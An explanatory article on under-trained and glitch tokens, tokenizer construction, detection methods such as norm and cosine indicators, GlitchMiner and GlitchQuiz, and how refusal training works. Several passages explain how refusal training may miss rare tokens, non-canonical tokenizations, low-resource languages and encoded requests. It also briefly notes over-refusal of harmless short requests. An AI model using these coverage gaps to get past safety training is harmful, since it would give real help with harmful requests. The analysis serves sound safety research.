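# Under-trained tokens and the limits of safety training in language models

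## How text reaches a language model and how the model learns to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, such as words, word fragments, symbols or single bytes. The network receives a list of numbers, one per token. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary that developers choose before they train the model. Some tokens in the vocabulary turn out to be rare or absent in the training text, and researchers call these under-trained tokens.

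Developers train most chat models to decline harmful requests. This safety training uses far less text than the rest of training, and most of that text is ordinary prose in widely used languages. The coverage of safety training is the range of inputs on which it produces the intended behaviour. Coverage may not extend to under-trained tokens, unusual ways of splitting text into tokens, languages with little written material online, or code and encoded text.

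### Building a vocabulary by hand

The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a method of data compression. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that a translation system with a fixed vocabulary could handle words outside its training text. The procedure splits every word of a sample text into characters, counts adjacent pairs, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

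Their demonstration uses a tiny text containing "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Here are the first seven merges, in a simplified version that omits their end-of-word marker and breaks ties by choosing the pair that comes first in the text.

| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo |
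| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | newest |

Ten letters and seven merges make 17 tokens. The sample text is now "low", "low + e + r", "newest" and "w + i + d + est", so only eight of the 17 still occur in it. The fragment "es" was merged into "est" everywhere it occurred. Later merges also absorbed every "lo", "ne" and "new", but all four fragments stay in the vocabulary. Sennrich and colleagues found one such fragment in their own data, "safeguar", which occurred only inside "safeguard". They saw no such fragments when they tested their system, and thought undoing the merge would easily solve the problem. Nine years later, Land and Bartolo (2024) found in *Fishing for Magikarp* that every model they tested used BPE and kept its intermediate fragments.

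To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest" is not in the sample. Merges 1 and 2 produce "est", merges 3 and 4 produce "low", and the result is "low + est". This is the canonical tokenization of "lowest", the one the tokenizer normally produces. The vocabulary also allows eight non-canonical tokenizations, including "lo + w + est" and six single letters. As Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?*, the number of non-canonical tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

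The canonical tokenization of "newer" is "new + e + r", which includes a leftover token that occurs nowhere in the encoded sample. A user who types this ordinary word would give the model that token.

Commercial tokenizers work the same way on a larger scale, except that they usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, while a character in many other scripts takes two or three. Like the toy version, commercial tokenizers split the text into words before merging, so no merge can cross from one word into the next. Their vocabularies have grown quickly. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) traces OpenAI's from about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 to 100,000 for GPT-4 and 200,000 for GPT-4o. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 151,669 and its successor Qwen3.5 has 248,077, according to *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026).

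### How a number gets a meaning

Suppose we number the toy vocabulary's letters from 1 to 10 in order of appearance and its merged tokens from 11 to 17. Then the model receives "lowest" as 14, 12 and "newer" as 16, 4, 5. It can't tell from the number 14 that the token contains an "l", or that it shares two letters with token 13. The model has to learn whatever it needs to know about a token from the tokens that appear around it.

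Each token's number points to a row in a table. The row is the token's embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers that represents the token inside the model. These values are random before training. During training, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text. After every batch of text, the training algorithm adjusts the model's numbers, including the embeddings, to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings.

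If a token never appears in the input, its row in the input table gets none of these adjustments. According to Land and Bartolo, the row either stays near its starting value, which is typically small, or shrinks towards zero if the developers apply weight decay, a routine that steadily reduces the size of the model's parameters. Many models have a second table for output, which gives every vocabulary entry a score as the possible next token. Every row in this table changes at every training step, and the rows of unseen tokens all drift in roughly the same direction, the one that makes the model least likely to produce them. A model with two separate tables can therefore learn thoroughly to avoid writing a token without learning anything about what it means when a user writes it.

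### Three bodies of text

Few developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does, so its Olmo 3 models are a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of their training.

Olmo 3 uses the same tokenizer as Olmo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the institute took its vocabulary from cl100k, which OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than building one from Olmo's own data. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) inferred what text went into cl100k from its merge list. The pair merged at each step must have been the most frequent pair at that point, so every merge limits the mixtures of languages and code that the developers could have used. Tens of thousands of merges together narrow the mixture down closely. The method was very accurate in tests on tokenizers with a known mixture, and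 it estimates that 63% of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code.

The second body of text is used for pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. For Olmo 3 it holds 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic documents and 7% from code. The developers kept only web pages that a language classifier marked as English. The text used to build the vocabulary, by contrast, was nearly two thirds code. This difference does not by itself leave any token under-trained, since 7% of the pretraining text is still 409 billion tokens. Tokens end up under-trained when their strings were frequent in the tokenizer's text but absent from the model's, and a developer who borrows a vocabulary cannot easily tell in advance which strings those are.

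Safety training draws on the third body of text. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version of the model, safety datasets supply 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (about 5%) and 26,671 of the 259,922 in the preference data that follow (about 10%). If each supervised safety example were a thousand tokens long, together they would contain about 1/54,000 as many tokens as the pretraining text. The main multilingual dataset is separate and similarly small, with 99,987 prompts in the supervised stage and 6,523 in the preference stage. It is intended to teach chat and basic command of other languages.

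### How the model learns to refuse

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering or declining questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large Llama model that receives the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with fragments of unrelated web pages. Turning such a model into an assistant takes several more stages, and most of the explicit training in refusal happens in two of them, supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

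**Supervised refusal examples.** Developers collect requests and pair each with the reply they want, a refusal for a harmful request and a helpful answer for a harmless one. Training then raises the probability of that reply token by token. Usually only the reply's tokens count towards the error, and the request serves as context. The model learns to begin its reply a certain way after certain kinds of request, and the examples determine which kinds. If nearly every short, blunt request in the safety data comes with a refusal, shortness becomes a cue for refusing and the model declines harmless requests too, which is called over-refusal. To guard against this, the training data in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) include harmless one-sentence tasks. A language model rewrote these from short safety prompts, keeping the sentence frame and, where it sounded natural, the sensitive wording.

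**Reward models.** It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, summarise the standard method. The fine-tuned model produces two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. From many such comparisons developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer *y* to a request *x* a score *r*. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring the first answer depends only on the difference between the scores:

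$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise the score of its answers minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on. The penalty doesn't help with requests unlike any in the comparisons.

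**Preference optimization.** Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It rests on a quantity *g*, the amount by which an answer has become more probable since this training began:

$$g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and π with the subscript 0 is the probability under the starting model. For each pair, training minimises the loss

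$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_+) - g(y_-)\,]\big)$$

where the plus sign marks the preferred answer and the minus sign the rejected one. The constant β sets how strongly the starting model holds the new one back. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round produce the largest adjustments. For safety, the natural pair is a refusal over an unsafe answer. In *How I Aligned Your Model* the model answers each harmful prompt three times, and the prompt yields a pair only if the model produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer. A harmful prompt that the model answers all three times drops out, so this stage works on requests where the model already wavers.

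In the two Olmo 3 chat models, supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the safety score. On the developers' safety evaluation, the 32-billion-parameter chat model scored 92.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 88.9 after preference training and 89.5 after a final round of reinforcement learning on chat, mathematics and code. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.5, 89.9 and 87.6 at the same stages. Later training therefore lowered both scores by two or three points overall. One likely reason is that many of Olmo's preference pairs contrast an answer from a large model with one from a very small model, and these answers differ in general quality but need not involve refusal. By contrast, the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 65.3 after preference training, then rose to 83.6 after an extended run of reinforcement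 learning.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

The tokenizer's text determined which tokens the model can take as input. The model learned most of what it understands from the pretraining text, and it learned when to refuse from the safety data, a tiny fraction of the whole. Whether that refusal extends to inputs that appeared only in the tokenizer's text or the pretraining text may depend on which of three kinds of input the model receives.

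Rare tokens are vocabulary entries that appeared in the text used to build the tokenizer but hardly ever in the text used to train the model. The fragment "new" in the toy example is one, and the best-known real case is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a string that several models could not handle. The model lacks a useful vector for such a token, so it may fail to recognise a harmful request that contains one, but it may also understand the request too poorly to help with it.

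Familiar tokens can also reach a model in an unfamiliar sequence. The word "cat" with its leading space is normally a single token, but the same text can be split into a space, a "c" and an "at". Each of these tokens is common and has a well-trained vector, but the sequence is new to the model if the tokenizer always produced the canonical tokenization for the pretraining text and the safety data. A user typing into a chat window will seldom cause this, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can feed it any sequence of tokens.

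A request can also express a familiar meaning in a rare language or format, such as a language with little text online, a computer program or a cipher. The tokens may be ordinary and the tokenization canonical. Pretraining text often contains such material, so the model may have learned to understand it even if the safety data had few or no examples of refusing requests written that way. This combination seems the most worrying, because a model that understands a harmful request but doesn't recognise that it should decline can give real help.

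A request can be unfamiliar to a model in both its language and its tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, was built almost entirely on English and split many other languages into long sequences of small fragments. If refusal rates differ between English and one of these languages, that difference alone doesn't show whether the language or the tokens caused it.

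## How vocabulary entries end up barely trained, and how they are found

Rumbelow and Watkins discovered " SolidGoldMagikarp" by accident while studying how GPT models arrange tokens in embedding space (*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, 2023). They sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each one, expecting a word typical of its cluster. Instead, the same few strings kept turning up, unrelated to the clusters. These strings lay unusually close to the average of all 50,257 token vectors.

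When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception". An instruction-following version of GPT-3 gave stranger answers, including evasions such as "I can't hear you", insults, and spellings of different words. Its answers sometimes changed between attempts, even at a setting where the same input should always give the same output.

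To see how many such tokens there were, Rumbelow and Watkins had the GPT-3 model repeat all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, which they then gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. ChatGPT could not reproduce 374 of them. Rumbelow and Watkins judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". Many of the confused tokens were pieces of familiar words. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics", so it had evidently learned something about these tokens, but not how to produce them on their own.

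Many of the weird strings look like text from Reddit threads, game log files or the back ends of online shops. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the sample used to build the tokenizer included such text and that the more carefully selected training text did not. The software developer Simon Willison suggests that the token " davidjl" refers to a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. Byte-pair encoding creates tokens from frequent strings, so a name attached to that many posts could get into the vocabulary. GPT-4 still misread the token in June 2023, for instance as "jndl" or "jspb".

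### Where the untrained entries come from

If under-trained tokens result from a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model, a model that borrows a tokenizer should have more of them than the model the tokenizer was made for. Land and Bartolo counted under-trained tokens in a wide range of models, several of which share a tokenizer. They tested the 2% of each model's vocabulary that seemed most likely to be under-trained.

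| Model | Tokenizer | Tokens tested | Confirmed under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 999 | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own, built from the model's training text | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 993 | 178 |

The number of under-trained tokens rose each time a developer reused a tokenizer and trained a model on different text from the tokenizer's. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, has the fewest under-trained tokens.

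These models differ in size and much else, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but size doesn't explain the pattern. In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, GPT-2 XL correctly repeated 43 of 85 anomalous tokens, while GPT-J, with four times as many parameters, repeated only 17. Yet GPT-J repeated all 200 ordinary words and random strings, and GPT-2 XL repeated 192. The smallest GPT-2 repeated 18 of the 85 anomalous tokens, but it also failed on 29 of the 200 ordinary words and random strings, so some of its failures on the anomalous tokens probably reflect general weakness.

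The same mismatch can arise inside one company. If developers build the tokenizer before filtering the training text, the strings they filter out stay in the vocabulary. A commenter on *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* suspects that this happened with GPT-4o, whose tokenizer contains many phrases from spam websites. The commenter's rough guess is that these phrases make up about a third of its Chinese tokens. Land and Bartolo also found tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that apparently come from Chinese advertisements.

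A single file can be enough to add a token to the vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, published the text used to train their tokenizer, which let Land and Bartolo trace individual tokens to their source. Several very long tokens came from one document, which showed how long a Java variable name can be by repeating a garbled piece of "Lorem ipsum". The token "Ostschwizertütsch", which relates to Swiss German dialects, came from one file of solutions to a word game. BPE counts how often a pair of units occurs, regardless of how many documents contain it, so one repetitive file can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can add to a pair's count.

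Processing errors have a similar effect. The vocabulary of Yi, a Chinese-English model, includes "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers often write a line break as a backslash followed by an "n", and a faulty script may have left the "n" attached to the next word. GPT-2's tokens for the tab and carriage return also appear untrained, which suggests its developers removed these characters from the training text, although users can still type them.

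Leftover merge fragments can go unused even when the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same text. Land and Bartolo's examples from GPT-NeoX are "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", evidently pieces of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit". GPT-2's vocabulary shows how such fragments form, because BPE numbers tokens in the order it creates them. Token 40240 is "oreAndOnline", 40241 is "InstoreAndOnline" and 40242 is "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". "Inst" probably came before nearly every copy of "oreAndOnline" in the sample, so that pair was about as frequent as the fragment itself and merged next. "Buyable" was then added for the same reason, which left the two shorter tokens with almost no use. The longest looks like a label from a shopping site's code, and a model trained on little such code would rarely see any of the three.

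Merging bytes also leaves fragments that do not correspond to any text. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, most Chinese characters take three bytes. BPE joins two units at a time, so it has to create a token for two of the three bytes before it can create one for the whole character. If the third byte always follows, the two-byte token falls out of use. Many vocabularies also have tokens for the 13 of 256 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8.

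Developers also leave some entries empty on purpose. Chat models use special tokens for purposes such as marking where a message begins, and developers include spares so they can add more markers later without changing the tokenizer. Jamba, a model from AI21, has 1,542 untrained special tokens. GPT-J's developers added 143 dummy entries to reach a vocabulary size that was easier to divide up. Some reserved tokens get trained by accident. Land and Bartolo found signs of training in markers they expected to be blank, probably because programming guides and code repositories mention these markers as ordinary text.

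An entry can also be unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces it from any text. The simplest test is to turn the token into text, tokenize that text again and see whether the same token comes back. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji that the developers added by hand fail this test, and their embeddings are clearly untrained.

### What training leaves behind in the embeddings

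People outside the lab that trained a model usually cannot count how often a token occurred in training. Land and Bartolo estimate this from patterns that unseen tokens show in the model's input and output embedding tables.

At each position in the training text, the network condenses the preceding tokens into a vector *h*. It then scores every vocabulary entry *i* by multiplying *h* with that entry's row *w* in the output table, and converts the scores into probabilities *p*. The loss *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The gradient for each row is

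$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

where *y* is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from the row. For the correct token, *p* − 1 is negative, so its row moves towards *h*. For every other token the gradient is positive, so the row moves away from *h*. Because no probability is exactly zero, every row moves at every step.

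The rows of unseen tokens drift in a common direction because they only ever move away from the vectors *h*, which are the same for every row.

In the input table, changing an absent token's row would leave the loss as it was. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, and only weight decay can change the row. If η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, then after *T* steps the row is

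$$e_i^{(T)} = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\, e_i^{(0)}$$

For example, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, 100,000 steps would shrink the row to about 5% of its starting length.

Each table gives an indicator. For the input table it is the norm, or length, of the token's row:

$$\lVert E_{\text{in},i} \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k E_{\text{in},ik}^2}$$

A very short row suggests that the token hardly ever appeared. For the output table, researchers first need a reference set *R* of tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders or the impossible bytes. They average the rows of these tokens and measure how far each other row points away from that average:

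$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} E_{\text{out},j} \qquad C_i = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{out},i}\cdot u}{\lVert E_{\text{out},i}\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

This quantity, the cosine distance, is 0 for a row that points the same way as the unused tokens, 1 for a row at right angles to them, and 2 for a row that points the opposite way. A low value suggests that the token was hardly ever the correct answer in training.

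When a model has separate input and output tables, Land and Bartolo use the norm, which needs no reference set and may be more sensitive. GPT-2, Gemma and Command R use a single table for both. Output updates then also move the rows of unseen tokens, so these models need the cosine distance. This may be why Rumbelow and Watkins's first idea, that the strange tokens had the shortest vectors, was wrong, at least for GPT-2.

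The norm also depends on how the developers applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, so unseen rows did not shrink and only the output table was useful for finding under-trained tokens. In GPT-NeoX, decay applied only to the rows used at each step, so the norms of unseen rows stayed well above zero, although a low norm was still a good predictor of under-training.

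### Checking the suspects

The indicators rank tokens by how suspicious they are but don't give a cutoff. Land and Bartolo therefore take the most suspicious 2% and try to make the model produce each token. One prompt shows the token echoed in about twenty identical trials and leaves the last answer blank. Another asks what the string means, and a third repeats it many times. If the token's probability stays below 1% in all three, they count it as confirmed under-trained. They leave out unreachable tokens and incomplete characters because these can't be put into a written prompt.

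The indicators could be tested directly on OLMo v1.7, because the Allen Institute for AI could supply the number of times each token occurred in training. All the indicators tracked these counts closely, from tokens that never appeared up to the most common ones, a range of ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo then ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens, and 191 failed. The 993 tokens in the top 2% included between 175 and 179 of these failures, depending on the indicator, so testing only those tokens would have found about nine in ten.

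For some other models, the shortlist was probably too short. The method cannot report more than 2% of a vocabulary, however many under-trained tokens it contains. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, 2,450 of the 2,966 tested tokens (83%) failed, so there are very likely more failures just outside the shortlist.

The prompts also misclassify tokens in both directions. Some tokens pass because the prompt repeats them so often, yet still cause errors in normal use. Others fail for reasons unrelated to rarity. A marker that appears only at the start of a text may be well trained as an input, even though the model never needs to output it. For example, the embedding of Jamba's start marker shows clear signs of training, but the model gives the marker a probability of about one in a hundred million. A model with a strong bias toward English may also translate a foreign string instead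 of repeating it.

When a model's weights are secret, researchers can only observe its behaviour. Land and Bartolo asked several commercial models to reformat a list of strings in a piece of code without changing them, and looked for strings that came back altered. They had good candidates for OpenAI's models, since several open models use the same tokenizer. Every OpenAI model before GPT-4o mishandled many of these candidates. Mistral's "medium" model failed on strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fits earlier signs that Mistral had built it from a Llama 2 model.

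### Searching by behaviour

A different approach defines a glitch token by what the model gets wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked the model to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and state its length. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed at least one of these tasks.

They tested seven models with three tokenizers, 182,517 tokens in all, and found 7,895 glitch tokens, or 4.3%. It isn't entirely clear which test produced this number. When they describe their method, they count failures on any of the three tasks, but when they list their contributions, they attribute the number to the repetition task alone.

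A user could trigger such a token just by leaving out a space, as one of their examples shows. GPT-3's text-davinci-003 correctly answered a question about "The Nitrome", a game studio. Without the space, the tokenizer produced the single token for "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry.

Li and colleagues sorted the tokens into five types by form and composition, and the models' wrong answers into another five. Spelling mistakes and random characters were the most common errors. The Daily Omnivore's *Glitch Token* (2025) reproduces several of the answers. Llama-2-13b-chat changed the German word "wurden" to "werden", and Mistral-7b-Instruct answered "}}^" with "^^^^". Asked to repeat "Assuming", text-davinci-003 restated the request. "Wurden" and "Assuming" are common words, so under-training is an unlikely cause of these two failures, but a definition based on behaviour still covers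 them.

Testing every token in a large vocabulary takes many queries. Li and colleagues noticed that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space, and used this in a search program called GlitchHunter. It links neighbouring tokens into a graph, divides the graph into clusters, tests the clusters for glitch tokens and refines them over several rounds. It needed 73% fewer queries and 80% less time than testing every token. Its precision reached 99.44%, but on average it found only 63.20% of the glitch tokens, perhaps because the rest lie outside the clusters.

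Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that leave the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token *t* and measure the entropy of its prediction, which is the usual measure of uncertainty:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid t)\,\log P(v \mid t)$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. If the model gives all its probability to one token, the entropy is 0. If it spreads the probability evenly over 100 tokens, the entropy is log 100, or about 4.6.

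Measuring this for every token would be no quicker than testing them all, so GlitchMiner estimates it. It starts from one token, *s*, and measures how the entropy would change if that token's embedding *e* shifted slightly. From this gradient it estimates the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens:

$$\hat H(t) \approx H(s) + \nabla_e H(s)\cdot(e_t - e_s)$$

A straight-line estimate like this is accurate only over short distances, so the search stays among near neighbours. The program tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy, and starts again. A suspect counts as a glitch token only if the model also fails to repeat it under two other prompt templates. Wu and colleagues adapted these templates from GlitchHunter and from Land and Bartolo.

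Across ten models, the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner chose included an average of 612 glitch tokens, and the first 2,000 included 980. Both counts are about a tenth higher than the best earlier method's. High entropy does not reveal every glitch token, though, because a model that confidently gives the wrong answer "distribute" has low entropy.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent count in *GlitchPatch*, a paper mainly about repair. They ran every vocabulary entry of ten open models through GlitchQuiz, a test several of them had published earlier that year. It uses the same three tasks as GlitchHunter and marks them strictly. The model must repeat the string byte for byte, spell its characters in the right order, and state its exact length. Again, an entry that fails any one task counts as a glitch token. By this standard, the share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary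 ranges from 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in Mistral-7B.

### Why the counts differ so much

Land and Bartolo typically found that 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary was severely under-trained. Tang and colleagues' figures are at least ten times higher. The difference does not seem to come from models getting worse, or from spelling and counting, judging by how many tokens Tang and colleagues report as failing under narrower definitions. Two of their models are closely related to models in the earlier study.

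| Test | Llama 3 and 3.1, 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo: probability below 1%, shortlist only | 556 (0.4%) | 53 (0.2%) |
| GlitchQuiz: fails repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 3,058 (9.6%) |
| GlitchQuiz: fails repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 4,400 (13.8%) |
| GlitchQuiz: fails any of the three tasks | 22,026 (17.2%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |

Land and Bartolo tested Llama 3 and Mistral 7B v0.3, whereas Tang and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B v0.2. Even so, adding the spelling and length tests only doubles the count, while switching from one repetition test to the other multiplies it by 21 for Llama and by 58 for Mistral.

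GlitchQuiz's repetition test is stricter than Land and Bartolo's. Suppose a model asked to repeat a token gives it a probability of 30% and gives some other string 40%. The model outputs the other string and fails GlitchQuiz, but it passes Land and Bartolo's test, which requires only 1%. Their prompts also show the token many times, and they count the best of three attempts, while GlitchQuiz simply prompts the model to repeat it. GlitchQuiz also tests the whole vocabulary, including incomplete characters, while Land and Bartolo's method covers at most 2% of it. But for OLMo, testing everything raised the count only from 175 to 191, so the stricter test is probably the main reason for the gap.

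The spelling and length tasks raise a different problem, because a model can fail them even on tokens that aren't rare. It could have seen a long technical term a million times and still miscount its letters. To repeat a token, a model only has to copy it from the prompt, but to spell it, the model has to know its letters. *SmartyHeaderCode*, a post about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, points out that the model may never have seen the token in a context that reveals them. Large models still learn to spell most words, which a group of Google researchers found surprising enough to call the "spelling miracle". A later post on glitch tokens, *The "spelling miracle"*, took its title from that phrase.

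Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task, so a failure must depend partly on the particular token, not only on a general inability to count. That is reasonable, but the cause could just as well be the token's length or unusual spelling as its rarity. Between 15% and 29% of their glitch tokens fail only the length task.

Their results also suggest that the model's general ability matters. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B have the same vocabulary, but the smaller model has 22,026 glitch tokens and the larger one has 15,878, so the tokenizer can't explain the difference. Similarly, Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma and 800 in the 7-billion-parameter version, although both use the same tokenizer.

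Both sets of numbers can be right, because they count different things. The low figures are the better estimate of how many tokens rarely appeared in training, and only they have been compared with real training counts. The high figures measure how often a model gets a token's exact characters wrong, whatever the cause. They are useful to someone whose product names or code identifiers must come out unchanged, but they don't show that a fifth of Mistral's vocabulary went untrained.

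### Reports from newer models

Models released after GPT-3 still have glitch tokens. Willison (2025) links to an exploration of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 that found many oddities by simply asking the models to repeat each token. They treated " Nameeee" sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression. *GlitchPatch* covers ten models, including several from 2026, such as Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, and finds thousands of glitch tokens in each by its broad definition.

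The evidence for the leading commercial models is thinner. Tang and colleagues name GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 as models where the problem persists, citing one source for each. The source for GPT-6 is a user's bug report about an endless loop of repeated tokens. Models can fall into loops for many reasons, so a loop alone is not evidence of an under-trained token.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes a different fault in Claude Opus 5. A short message that referred to missing text caused the model to write that text itself, as if it were continuing the user's message. Hruss compares this to the behaviour of a model that has only been pretrained. The blog Austin's Nerdy Things reports sending Opus 5 a related trigger, a few ordinary punctuation marks, 649 times, and quotes an observer's explanation that the model mistakes the user's turn for an unfinished one. The words and punctuation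 in these messages are common, and the fault seems to lie in how the model recognises who is speaking. Among earlier Claude models, Land and Bartolo confirmed a few problem tokens in Claude 2.1, but none of their candidates worked on Claude 3, which apparently has a different tokenizer.

GPT-5 provides the best-documented case. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The answer was in the wrong language and script but close in meaning, so GPT-5 had apparently learned roughly what the token means but could not reproduce it.

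GPT-5's weights are secret, but OpenAI has published those of a related model, gpt-oss, which uses almost the same tokenizer. Finke measured the norms of the rows in its embedding table and found about 936 that were very small. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation gives a vocabulary size of 201,088, so these rows make up about 0.5% of the vocabulary, which is within Land and Bartolo's usual range. But nearly all of them are for reserved special tokens or single bytes that rarely or never occur alone, so hardly any stand for text that a user might type.

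The strings that looked out of place had long rows instead. The longest rows outside English included those for phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites and for Abkhaz words. Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and asked GPT-5, gpt-oss and their smaller versions to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. Every OpenAI model recognised some of the phrases, but none recognised certain others. Claude 4, which served as a control, always answered correctly. Finke concludes that the recognised phrases occurred in OpenAI's training data at least a few times and that the others probably did not. Phrases that the models recognised also tended to have more GitHub search results (rank correlation 0.448).

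If the unrecognised phrases were absent from training, weight decay should have shrunk their rows. Finke does not explain why they weren't short. One commenter replied that many things affect an embedding's norm, and that the argument from weight decay only holds if the model has separate input and output tables and its developers applied decay to the input table. A search for short rows in gpt-oss would have missed these tokens, and Finke identified the faulty ones only by prompting the models.

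## Why refusal and preference training can miss unfamiliar input

Land and Bartolo found that usually no more than 1% of the tokens in a model's vocabulary are severely under-trained. Many more must be missing from the safety data, which are tens of thousands of times smaller than the pretraining text. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of a model's tokens appear in the open safety datasets, although this would require only a dataset and a tokenizer.

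The closest figures are for other kinds of fine-tuning data. In *Vocabulary-level Memory Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Williams and Aletras (2023) counted how many of GPT-2's tokens occur in each of the nine English datasets of GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. Six datasets used no more than half of the vocabulary, and the smallest used less than 4%. The largest used about 94%, so enough English text can cover nearly all of a mostly English vocabulary. But the largest dataset used only 15% of the vocabulary of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. Many current models also have large multilingual vocabularies, so English safety data probably don't contain most of their tokens.

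The way developers write safety data further limits the range of input it covers. Models generated 77.6% of the prompts in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), an open dataset for safety training, and a model that has learned never to write a token won't put it into a prompt. Most open safety datasets are also in English. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open safety datasets, found a clear lack of data in other languages.

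In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how varied the wording is in three safety datasets. Their main measure was entropy, which rises as a text uses a wider range of tokens. Replies in general instruction data had an entropy of 12.05, equivalent to an even choice among about 4,200 tokens. The safety replies had 9.18, 10.05 and 11.11, equivalent to about 580, 1,060 and 2,210 tokens. With the requests included, the most varied safety dataset slightly exceeded the general data, at 12.30 against 12.18. So the repetition is mainly in the refusals, which reuse stock phrases, while the requests can be about as varied as ordinary ones.

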